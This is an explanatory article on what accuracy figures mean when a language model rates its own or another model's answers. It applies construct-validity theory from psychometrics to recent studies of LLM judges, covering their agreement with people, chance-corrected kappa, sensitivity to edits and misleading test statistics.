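# What accuracy scores measure when an AI model rates its own or another model's outputs

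## How a model-rated accuracy figure is made, and what validity asks of it

Developers and researchers often summarize an AI model's performance with an accuracy score, which is the share of its answers to a set of questions that are correct. When an answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, a few lines of code can check it. When the answer is in ordinary sentences, a second AI model now often reads the question and answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Sometimes the model that wrote the answer also judges it. The score may then measure something that tends to accompany accuracy rather than accuracy itself.

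Papers call a model that rates answers an "LLM judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), a "grader" or an "autorater", among other names. The word "rater" covers all of these, as well as people and ordinary programs that mark answers. The rated model is the one that wrote the answers. In self-rating, the same model writes and rates the answers.

### From 1,000 answers to one number

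Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 short factual questions and has a second model rate the answers. The rater marks 620 correct, 280 incorrect and 100 "not attempted" because the first model declined to answer. The developer reports an accuracy of 62%. This is the rated accuracy, the share of outputs that the rater marks as correct. The true accuracy, the share of outputs that are in fact correct under the stated definition of correct, may be higher or lower, and the 62% alone isn't enough to tell which.

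*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, is a close real counterpart to the example. It cuts an older OpenAI question set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. One of them is about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The rater is also a model and uses the same three verdicts, but the headline number is an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the example those shares are 62% and 620/900, or 68.9%, which gives an F1 of 65.3%. The same verdicts therefore yield three defensible numbers, up to almost seven points apart, whether or not the verdicts are right.

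### Ways of marking an answer

The oldest automatic method is exact match, in which a program compares the output, character by character, with a reference answer. It is consistent but rigid. If the reference is "Hyung Won Chung", exact match marks "Hyungwon Chung" wrong, although OpenAI's rater instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) count that spelling as correct. For computer code, a better method is to run it against a set of tests. "Correct" then means that the code passed the tests, so a bug they miss doesn't lower the score. In a human verdict, a person marks the output and can allow for differences in spelling and phrasing, but this is slow, and people make mistakes and disagree.

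A model that takes the person's place either decides whether an answer means the same as a reference answer or, with no reference, has to determine the right answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared both set-ups with human marking on two sets of hard academic questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, showed the rated model only the question, and kept the correct option as the reference. Raters with the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and even the small model Qwen3-4B came close to that level. Raters without the reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

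The questions in that experiment were so specialised that the human markers, too, could only compare each answer with the reference. The result therefore shows only that models are good at telling whether two answers match. If the reference is wrong, the person and the model make the same mistake, and Haas and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in the original OpenAI set.

When a model rates its own output and has a reference answer, it mostly compares the two. If it has no reference, it checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, and it may also favor its own output.

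Model rating spread because the alternatives don't suit what models now produce. Multiple choice is easy to mark, but it only tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. Exact match doesn't work for free-form answers. People can read them, but twenty models answering 1,000 questions produce 20,000 answers, and people have to start again with every new version. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found four assumptions behind model rating in the papers they reviewed: that models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they cost less. They accept the last in the narrow sense that model rating is usually cheaper than paying people. The first two assumptions concern validity.

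### Constructs, and what counts as evidence

Measuring accuracy requires a definition of what counts as a correct answer. *SimpleQA Verified* asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and its reference answer is 200. One model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grading rule has to settle whether that is close enough to count as correct.

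Haas and colleagues found the case by having the older rater mark each answer ten times, at a setting that deliberately makes its output random, and then reading the answers on which its verdicts disagreed most. This tested the rater's reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same verdict on the same item. Here the verdicts varied because the rater's instructions didn't make clear how close a number had to be. When the researchers added acceptable ranges to the reference answers, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model and the 1,073 questions were unchanged.

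Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s, and their terms apply here. A construct is the property that someone claims a score measures, in this case accuracy in a stated sense. Operationalization means turning the construct into a procedure that produces numbers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A perfectly reliable rater can still produce scores that lack construct validity, for instance if it marks every answer that contains a spelling mistake as wrong.

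A committee of the American Psychological Association developed the idea of construct validity, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave it its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers were used to validating a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of the same people. Cronbach and Meehl asked how to validate a test when no criterion is fully adequate. In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence, because the test might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition.

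An agreement rate between a model rater and human markers shows how well the rater predicts human verdicts. Those verdicts may not measure accuracy, so that claim needs separate support. Cronbach and Meehl were wary of criteria for this reason, noting that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. They also described how a measure can come to be trusted over its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Model raters might likewise come to be trusted over human markers. But agreement with touch alone would not have justified that trust in thermometers. It also took further evidence, such as steady melting points and a regular relation to gas pressure.

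Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick moved validity from the test to the meaning people give its scores: "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". The 62% may be very well supported as the share of these 1,000 answers that agree with the reference answers, but it has much less support as a measure of how often the model tells the truth, even though the rater, the questions and the number are the same. Messick had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

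Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow. For example, a set of trivia questions doesn't test whether a model gets long explanations right. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the test is meant to measure affects the scores, as when a rater gives credit for confident prose. Messick thought both occur in every assessment.

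*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposes deciding which evidence to collect by writing out the steps that lead from a score to a conclusion, which Kane called the interpretive argument, and then testing the weakest of them. In the example, the first step might be that the rater marked 620 answers correct, so about 620 are correct. The second is that the model got about 62% of these questions right, so it would get about 62% of similar questions right. The third is that it does so on short factual questions, so its users can expect similar accuracy. A check against human markers supports only the first step. Kane worried that people choose the evidence that is easiest to get and treat it as sufficient.

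### Four levels between the word and the number

These ideas reached machine learning largely through Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*. Their subject was scores that governments, schools and hospitals use to make decisions about people. One of their cases is a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They argued that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as one thing, and so lose sight of the gap where the errors get in. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, then carried the argument over to generative AI. They used a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier had set out in *Measurement Validity* (2001), which separates four levels. For the example figure they look like this:

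| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people may mean by the word | "Accuracy": being right, not misleading anyone, admitting ignorance, getting the important things right |
| Systematized concept | The definition that the researchers adopt | The share of short factual questions to which the model gives an answer that agrees with the reference answer and contradicts it nowhere; declining to answer earns nothing |
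| Indicator | The procedure that produces the scores | The rater model, its instructions, the reference answers and the counting rule |
| Score | The result | 620 of 1,000, or 62% |

The scheme is useful because it separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the indicator. Someone who argues that a model should score higher for admitting ignorance than for inventing an answer is disputing the definition. A complaint that the rater accepted 180 stars as 200 is about the indicator, and more careful marking could settle it. Adcock and Collier use "measurement validity" to mean whether the scores capture the definition the researchers adopted, and they treat the quality of that definition as a separate debate.

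Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. One of their examples is tests of mathematical reasoning. The makers of one test had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, and the makers of another were thinking of how AI might contribute to mathematical research, but neither had a fully worked-out definition. Skipping the definition is especially easy when a model is the rater, because a developer can ask it whether an answer is "accurate" and get a verdict without writing down what the word means.

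### The checks that model raters have passed

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, three of which come up most often in discussions of model raters. Face validity, which they call a sniff test, means that the scores look plausible. A score of 3% for a middling model would fail this test and suggest a bug. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that the scores do not track something other than the construct. If a rater's verdicts vary with the length or polish of equally correct answers, it is partly measuring length or polish.

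The last two come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They discuss a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated each other on several traits that the researchers also measured with a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated with the test's measure of courtesy at only 0.13. The method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. From such cases, Campbell and Fiske drew a distinction that also fits model raters. They defined reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones, with a continuous scale in between. Running the same rater twice is at the reliability end of that scale, while comparing its verdicts with those of people who look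 up each fact in independent sources is near the validity end.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al.) argues that model raters have been tested often for reliability but little for validity, and that the validity checks have mostly covered convergent and face validity. Early studies correlated model scores with human scores from existing test sets and treated the correlation as enough to justify using the models as raters. Other studies had raters explain their verdicts and checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how the rater had reached the verdict. Those checks test only face validity, which is weak evidence here because language models are very good at sounding plausible when they are wrong.

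They also doubt the human scores. The annotators for SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of text summaries, received a definition of "fluency". Of three papers that tested model raters against SummEval, one used that definition but mixed in irrelevant material, one wrote its own, and one gave none. Some used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, although the annotators had used 1 to 5. These differences make a high correlation between model and human scores hard to interpret.

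The criticism in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies only partly to accuracy figures. It is a position paper based on an admittedly non-exhaustive reading of frequently cited work, and many of its cases concern fluency, harmfulness and other qualities on which reasonable people differ. The criticism loses much of its force for short factual questions with a sound reference answer, such as an artist's birth date, because agreement with careful human markers is then fairly good evidence of validity. It still applies where the rater has no reference answer, or where the answers are long enough for style to influence the rating. The practice it criticises has also persisted. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine as tuning a rater, scoring everything with it and then reporting its correlation with a chosen reference metric, which covers one aspect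 of validity.

### Four facts to ask for

*LLJ Cards* lists 45 questions for people who build and use model raters. Someone who sees an accuracy figure in an announcement can judge it fairly well with four facts.

The first is what counted as correct. The 62% would change if near misses passed, or if the developer excluded the 100 unattempted questions. The second is whether a program, a person, or a model rated the answers and, if it was a model, which one and whether it had reference answers. Raters differ in how often they pass wrong answers and fail right ones, which changes the figure.

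A reader also needs to know how independent the rater was of the model it rated. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that independence is a matter of degree. A model rating its own answers without a reference is about the least independent rater possible.

The fourth fact covers which questions the developer used, how it chose them, and what settings and instructions the rater had. The instructions can make a large difference. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set of factual questions, changing only the rater's prompt raised the rater's agreement with human experts on whether an answer was wrong or not attempted from 75.27% to 97.58%.

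## What the rater is asked, and what its verdicts respond to

A rater answers the question in its instructions, and "is this accurate?" can mean at least five different questions. Their answers are the same for most outputs, so only an unusual output can show the difference between them.

Suppose someone asks a model which planet is closest to Earth on average, and it correctly answers "Mercury". Venus comes nearer to Earth than any other planet, but it also spends long periods on the far side of the Sun, and Mercury's average distance is smaller. Most people would guess Venus. Suppose the person who wrote the test did too, so the reference answer is "Venus".

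| What "accurate" means | What the rater compares the output with | Verdict on "Mercury" |
|---|---|---|
| True of the world | The actual distances | Correct |
| Matches a reference answer | "Venus" | Incorrect |
| Supported by a given source | A passage that says only that Venus makes the closest approach | Not supported |
| Contradicts nothing in a list of facts | "Venus makes the closest approach to Earth"; "Mercury orbits closest to the Sun" | No contradiction |
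| Plausible to the rater | Whatever the rater learned in training | Incorrect, if it learned that the answer is Venus |

Each standard also lets through a different kind of bad answer. If the rater checks for contradictions with a list of facts, an answer that changes the subject passes. If it checks for support in a source, a false statement copied from that source passes. If it has nothing to compare the answer against, it passes any claim it already treats as true, even a false one.

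### Which question the instructions put

Papers often report the third standard under a name that suggests the first. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines two ways to label an answer as a hallucination, the field's word for content that a model made up. The first label applies if any claim in the answer is unsupported by the reference. The second applies only if a claim contradicts the reference or is untrue. The two give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ when the added detail is true but missing from the short reference. If the reference is "Alexander Fleming" and the model answers that Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, only the first label applies.

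*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) instructs the rater to split an answer into claims, look for each claim in a set of source sentences, and enter "No" both for invented claims and for claims that are simply missing from the sources. The share of supported claims is a reasonable measure of how closely a model keeps to its sources, but using it as an accuracy score penalises a model for adding correct information that the sources lack.

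*HalluScan* (2026) mixes two standards in one score. Its rater checks each claim against both the supplied context and general knowledge, but the formula for the score counts the claims that the context supports. The rater therefore has to decide case by case how to judge a claim that is common knowledge but absent from the context. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests how recent a model's knowledge is, marks its two standards separately. Its rater gives one mark from 0 to 2 for factual correctness and another for agreement with the reference answer, and only the second enters the results.

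*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives the rater different instructions depending on whether it has a reference answer. Without one, the rater scores how truthful an answer is, and an answer that declines to repeat a popular misconception should score high. With one, it scores consistency with the reference, so an answer that expresses uncertainty scores high only if the reference is uncertain too. Providing a reference answer is usually described as a way to make a rater more reliable, but here it also changed what the score measured.

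*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who claims a model hallucinated should first specify the "reference world" that settles what is true, the part of it that the model had access to, and the rule for resolving conflicts, such as whether a retrieved document overrides what the model learned in training. In the Mercury example, naming the reference world would be enough to show readers that it was an answer key.

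A rater may not apply the standard it is given. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared faithfulness scores from a model and from people for short interpretations of what someone had said. The model marked down interpretations that went beyond the literal words, including some that people thought were right. It gave top marks to others that repeated the topic of the original but explained almost nothing. In these cases, the scores followed shared wording more closely than meaning.

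### When a report of an error counts as an error

Changing the question put to the rater can reverse a finding. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew a published claim for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. The experiment used teams of three AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps. A planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip together, and Rodrigues planted errors in what they were told. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport and required it to repeat them in every update. The agents exchanged no messages in one condition, while in the other each agent's full output went to its two teammates.

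The rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received one output at a time with six true facts about the trip (destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and length). It listed the facts that the output contradicted, and any incompatible statement counted as a contradiction. An output's score was the number of facts the rater listed, divided by six. With agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the average score was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them. Rodrigues took the increase of 0.265 (95% interval 0.225 to 0.305) to mean that one agent's error had contaminated the others. The same claim appeared in a June 2026 preprint, based on earlier runs in which the rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658. Nobody can re-score those runs because they saved only the rater's summaries. The later, unpublished runs saved the outputs.

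Many of those outputs contained sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". A planner that writes this has noticed the error and correctly attributed it to the booking record. But the rater counted a contradiction because the sentence names a city incompatible with the true destination. The rater was therefore measuring how often a wrong value appeared in the text, while the contamination claim was about how often agents adopted one.

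For the re-score, three models from three companies labelled each of the six facts in 1,832 outputs. The possible labels were that the output asserted a wrong value as its own, that it only attributed a wrong value to someone else or presented it as one side of a conflict, that it asserted the correct value, or that it didn't mention the fact. At least two of the three had to agree. The averages for the Haiku teams were:

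| Share of facts per output | No messages | All messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater: contradicted | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New raters: wrong value mentioned at all | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| of which attributed to someone else | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| of which asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last difference is −0.0208, with a 95% interval from −0.0458 to +0.0041, so it is indistinguishable from zero, and the interval excludes anything near the original increase. The planners and advisors receiving the booking agent's messages produced 50 of the outputs. By majority label, 49 of these outputs attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

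The original rater's mistakes in counting such reports didn't cancel when Rodrigues subtracted one condition's rate from the other. Agents can report a teammate's error only if they see it, and the conditions differed in whether agents saw teammates' messages. The change in the mention rate is the change in asserted errors plus the change in attributed ones: 0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204. The second term is bias, which running more trials would not have reduced.

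Rodrigues also calculated the maximum bias. The planner and the advisor write five of every eight scored outputs, and the planted error affects two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If each of those outputs mentions both wrong values and adopts neither, the score rises by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. The measured rise from attributed values was 0.204, so sharing messages produced nearly the largest possible false increase. The booking agent asserted its wrong city in 96% of its outputs when it worked alone and in 80% when it could read its teammates' objections, but the old score missed this improvement because it counted a wrong city whether the agent asserted it or only mentioned it. A developer who used that score to choose between designs would have favored agents that ignored a teammate's mistake over agents that pointed it out.

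The question was at fault, and a better rater wouldn't have prevented this. The new labels came from three newer models instead of GPT-4o-mini, but when Rodrigues counted them by the old rule, they largely reproduced the old result.

The corrected number is less secure than the diagnosis. Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for human labelling before the re-score began, but those verdicts are still pending, so no person has yet checked the labels. The three raters agreed well with each other, which shows that they are reliable but not that they are correct. A control experiment shows that the new score rises when agents assert errors, though nearly all of that rise came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state them. All the outputs come from one experimental set-up with 13 handwritten scenarios, and only ten of the Haiku trials had shared messages. The agents' instructions also asked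 them to flag conflicts, which encourages the kind of sentence at issue. With agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3, two of 40 teammate outputs did assert the wrong city.

Results were mixed in 40 new trials per condition, run in November 2026 and rated by two Claude models. Shared messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.0505 if both raters had to agree on an error, but raised it by 0.0161 (0.0024 to 0.0299) if either was enough. Rodrigues had committed to the less favourable reading in such a case, so doesn't claim a null result for these trials. The rate of mentions rose under both rules, even when Rodrigues removed the invitations to flag conflicts. So there is strong evidence that the original rater mistook reports for errors in these teams, but weaker evidence that sharing messages never spreads errors.

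### Whether verdicts move when correctness moves

Even when a rater is asked the right question, its verdicts may not depend on the answer it is rating. For example, a rater that marks every output correct never contradicts itself, and its verdicts don't change with an answer's length or formatting. It would pass every test of consistency and bias that leaves the answer's correctness unchanged, even though its verdicts would carry no information about which outputs are correct.

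A software bug can make a rater appear to find no wrong answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a first round of model rating produced 190 verdicts of "correct", none of "incorrect" and 10 of "retracted", giving a very small model an accuracy of 100% on trivia questions. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. The rater had returned "INCORRECT" where it should have, but the program that read its replies searched for the word "CORRECT", found it inside "INCORRECT", and recorded those verdicts as "correct". The researchers recommend checking for impossible distributions before trusting any label, which takes almost no effort.

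Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edit an output slightly and see whether the rater's verdict changes. Invariance, S, is the probability that the rater's verdict stays the same when an edit, such as reformatting a sentence, doesn't change the correct verdict. Construct sensitivity, R, is the probability that the rater's verdict changes when the correct verdict does. It differs from plain sensitivity, which is the share of correct outputs that a rater marks correct. An ideal rater has S = 1 and R = 1.

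Neither number limits the other, because the two kinds of edit don't overlap. The constant rater has S = 1 and R = 0. A rater that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R gives both of these useless raters 0.5, the same as a rater that tosses a coin, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both numbers. Research that shows only that raters withstand changes in length, order or formatting therefore provides no evidence about R.

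R counts any change of verdict, whatever its direction, so a rater that marked every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right would score 1 on both S and R. The two scores show whether verdicts follow the construct, but only a comparison with known answers can show whether they follow it in the right direction.

The experiment tested judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a narrower construct than accuracy. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others kept the scope but strengthened the claim by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". People decided which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model would have meant testing models against a model. Three annotators independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and they agreed about 85% of the time.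 An edit counted only if most of them saw the intended change. The models used as raters came from different families than the models that wrote and screened the edits.

The annotators also found that some padding meant to be harmless, such as "as is well known", added a claim that wasn't in the evidence. Even after the researchers fixed this, people couldn't agree on whether extra detail changes a claim. The researchers therefore dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence, and S is based on changes of format, style and word order.

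Each of the seven raters graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each rater that kept S at 0.90 or above. At those cut-offs, the raters on average changed their verdicts after about 5% of the edits that shouldn't matter (S = 0.945) and 32% of those that should (R = 0.319). Widening a claim's scope changed 38% of verdicts, increasing its strength changed 26%, and deleting a hedge changed 21%. R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

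Part of the low R comes from the method, because a rater may notice an edit and lower its grade without crossing the cut-off, and requiring a high S makes the cut-offs conservative. All seven raters were also small or inexpensive models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest raters of late 2026. A hedge is also subtler than a wrong birth date. The abstract reports how the two kinds of overclaiming respond when a model is told to be accurate, but the body lists that experiment as not yet done. The main result does establish that a rater can be very stable and still miss most of the changes it is meant to detect.

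*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found something similar with much larger edits. It kept the conversation and the marking criterion fixed and rewrote each response to reverse whether it met the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Vague criteria and badly constructed rewrites may explain some of the cases where it didn't, as the paper acknowledges.

Before Chen and colleagues' study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) had already tested raters with edits that should lower a score and edits that shouldn't. Raters often gave a damaged answer the same score as the original, and they marked down a significant number of answers whose edits were harmless. When a rater didn't lower its score for the damage, its written explanation seldom mentioned the damage either. Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had measured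 both properties in raters before. They do go further than the 2024 paper by having people confirm each edit and by comparing raters at the same level of invariance.

### What agreement with people is worth

The usual check on a rater is its agreement with human labels. This agreement measures neither S nor R, and it depends on how hard the labels are to guess.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five public label sets, four of which contain pairs of responses with a label for the better one. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of letters, then measured how often the predictors picked the response labeled better. Guessing would give 50%. The predictors reached 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 67.4% on the human votes of MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions. On the fifth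 set, which has no pairs, surface features predicted the labels only slightly better than chance. These results describe the labels that raters have to match and don't show that raters themselves rely on surface features.

RewardBench was designed to keep the preferred response from being systematically longer. The preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rater that always chose the shorter one would be right 59.7% of the time. A rater that agreed with 70% of the labels would be only about 10 percentage points more accurate than that.

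Another correction deals with agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two raters agree beyond what their overall tendencies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each mark 90 of 100 answers correct and 10 incorrect, and both mark the same 84 correct and the same 4 incorrect. Observed agreement is 88%. If the model's verdicts were assigned at random in the same proportions, both verdicts would be "correct" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and "incorrect" with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A rater that marks everything correct agrees with the person 90% of the time, more often than the model does. But its chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

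Kappa depends on the share of answers marked correct, so kappas from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If the person and the model had each marked half of the answers correct, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both raw agreement and kappa for 21 model raters from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. The raters chose between two responses, rather than marking single answers, on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels concern objective correctness. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every rater. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

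Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench this can explain only about half of it. People could vote for either response or for a tie. The paper's raw agreement leaves out the items that people called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, which fits three equally common verdicts. A kappa of 0.511 then corresponds to observed agreement of 67%, compared with the reported 84.9%. So about 17 of the 34 points come from including the ties, and the other 16 from the correction for chance. RewardBench has no ties, and the same rater's raw agreement of 95.6% and kappa of 0.898 there are close to what the formula predicts for two equally common labels. Both effects inflate raw agreement, so the gap of 34 to 41 points doesn't measure chance agreement alone.

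The ranking of the raters also depended on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 raters on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, according to the paper's list of kappas. This was the largest such shift, and the body of the paper correctly gives it as 15 places, while the abstract gives 14. Rank exaggerates the differences between raters on MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas fall within 13.5 points, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. But Llama's JudgeBench kappa of 0.283 is also low in absolute terms. A rater that predicts people's preferences tolerably well may be poor at telling which of two answers is right.

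Norman and colleagues also tested consistency by repeating the same comparisons and by swapping the order of the two responses. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent rater on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It was also the most biased by position, favoring one of the two positions about 69% of the time, when an unbiased rater would split evenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favored one position about 62% of the time. A rater can be both consistent and biased, since one that always picks the first response is perfectly repeatable. High reliability was also expected because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output least random. They also switched off or limited most of the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the results might differ with it on.

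### Borrowed statistics that describe the test

People who want to assess a rater without human verdicts for comparison have begun to borrow statistics from educational testing. These statistics can reflect the answers the rater marked rather than how good the rater is.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied several such methods to Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user questions. Four model raters compared pairs of answers, scored them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The five scores failed to explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about 90% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. Most pairs of scores also had correlations above 0.93. This suggests poor discriminant validity, although better models may really be better on several criteria at once, which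 would raise the correlations too.

The benchmark then converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, using a method from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. After this step, the criteria seemed to explain almost all of the variation, but the conversion had only hidden the inconsistencies. These were older raters on one benchmark, so the percentages have probably changed, but converting verdicts into a ranking can hide inconsistencies whichever raters produced them.

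Feuer and colleagues also relied on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For yes-or-no items, this becomes the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which examiners use to check whether a test's questions rank students consistently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined what KR-20 measures when a model does the marking. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a list of ten points, and 180 of its replies were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points, nearly always because it credited something the answer didn't contain.

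KR-20 came out at 0.5223 for the model's verdicts. For the error-free verdicts it was 0.5231. Someone who read 0.52 as the reliability of the rater would have given a perfect rater the same mediocre mark. The formula shows why. For a list of K points,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single points / variance of the total scores)

In Zhu's data, about 55% of the points were present, so each has a variance of about 0.55 × 0.45, and the ten variances add up to 2.5. The total scores had a variance of 4.7 (a standard deviation of 2.16). KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or about 0.52, and the calculation uses no information about the rater. If all the answers had been equally good, the totals would have varied little and KR-20 would have been near zero, however accurate the marking. In simulations with the rater's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01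 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

Errors can even raise the coefficient. Random mistakes at the model's actual error rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the model's mistakes clustered in particular answers and questions, which spread out the totals and brought it back to 0.52. A higher alpha or KR-20 therefore doesn't show that one rater is more accurate than another, even when both mark the same answers.

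The other two statistics can be mistaken for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. For the error-free verdicts, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often a result would match the one from a much longer checklist of the same kind, so it counts the checklist's short length as a source of error. With a pass mark of five points, it was 0.78 for perfect marking and 0.81 for the model, so the less accurate rater scored higher. The model's pass-or-fail decisions actually matched the correct ones 93% of the time.

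Zhu tested one rater on answers to 13 usable questions, and the rater's task, finding prepared sentences in a text, is easier than checking facts. The argument doesn't depend on those details. When a single rater works from a single set of instructions, the data can't show how much of the result comes from the rater and how much from the answers. Zhu's simplest safeguard is to also calculate any such statistic on verdicts known to be correct, which shows what a perfect rater would have scored.

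When the correct verdicts aren't known, the remaining option is to vary the instructions and see whether the rater's verdicts change. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this with 25 raters and 880 items. It compared each rater's agreement with itself when a request was reworded and when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

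## How a rater's mistakes change the accuracy figure

A rater lowers the accuracy figure when it fails a correct answer and raises it when it passes an incorrect one. If these mistakes happen to mostly cancel, the figure can be nearly right even when the rater is often wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model that checked whether recommended items were in a catalog made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, which together moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

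### Two error rates and one figure

Three quantities determine the figure: the model's true accuracy, θ, the rater's sensitivity, q1, and its specificity, q0, which is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The rater passes q1 of the correct answers, which contributes θ·q1 to the figure. It also wrongly passes 1 − q0 of the incorrect answers, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Therefore

rated accuracy = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

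Suppose model A rates its own answers, while an outside rater marks model B's:

| | Model A, rating itself | Model B, outside rater |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy θ | 70% | 75% |
| Sensitivity q1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Specificity q0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct answers passed, as a share of all answers | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Incorrect answers passed, as a share of all answers | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Rated accuracy | 83.6% | 73.8% |

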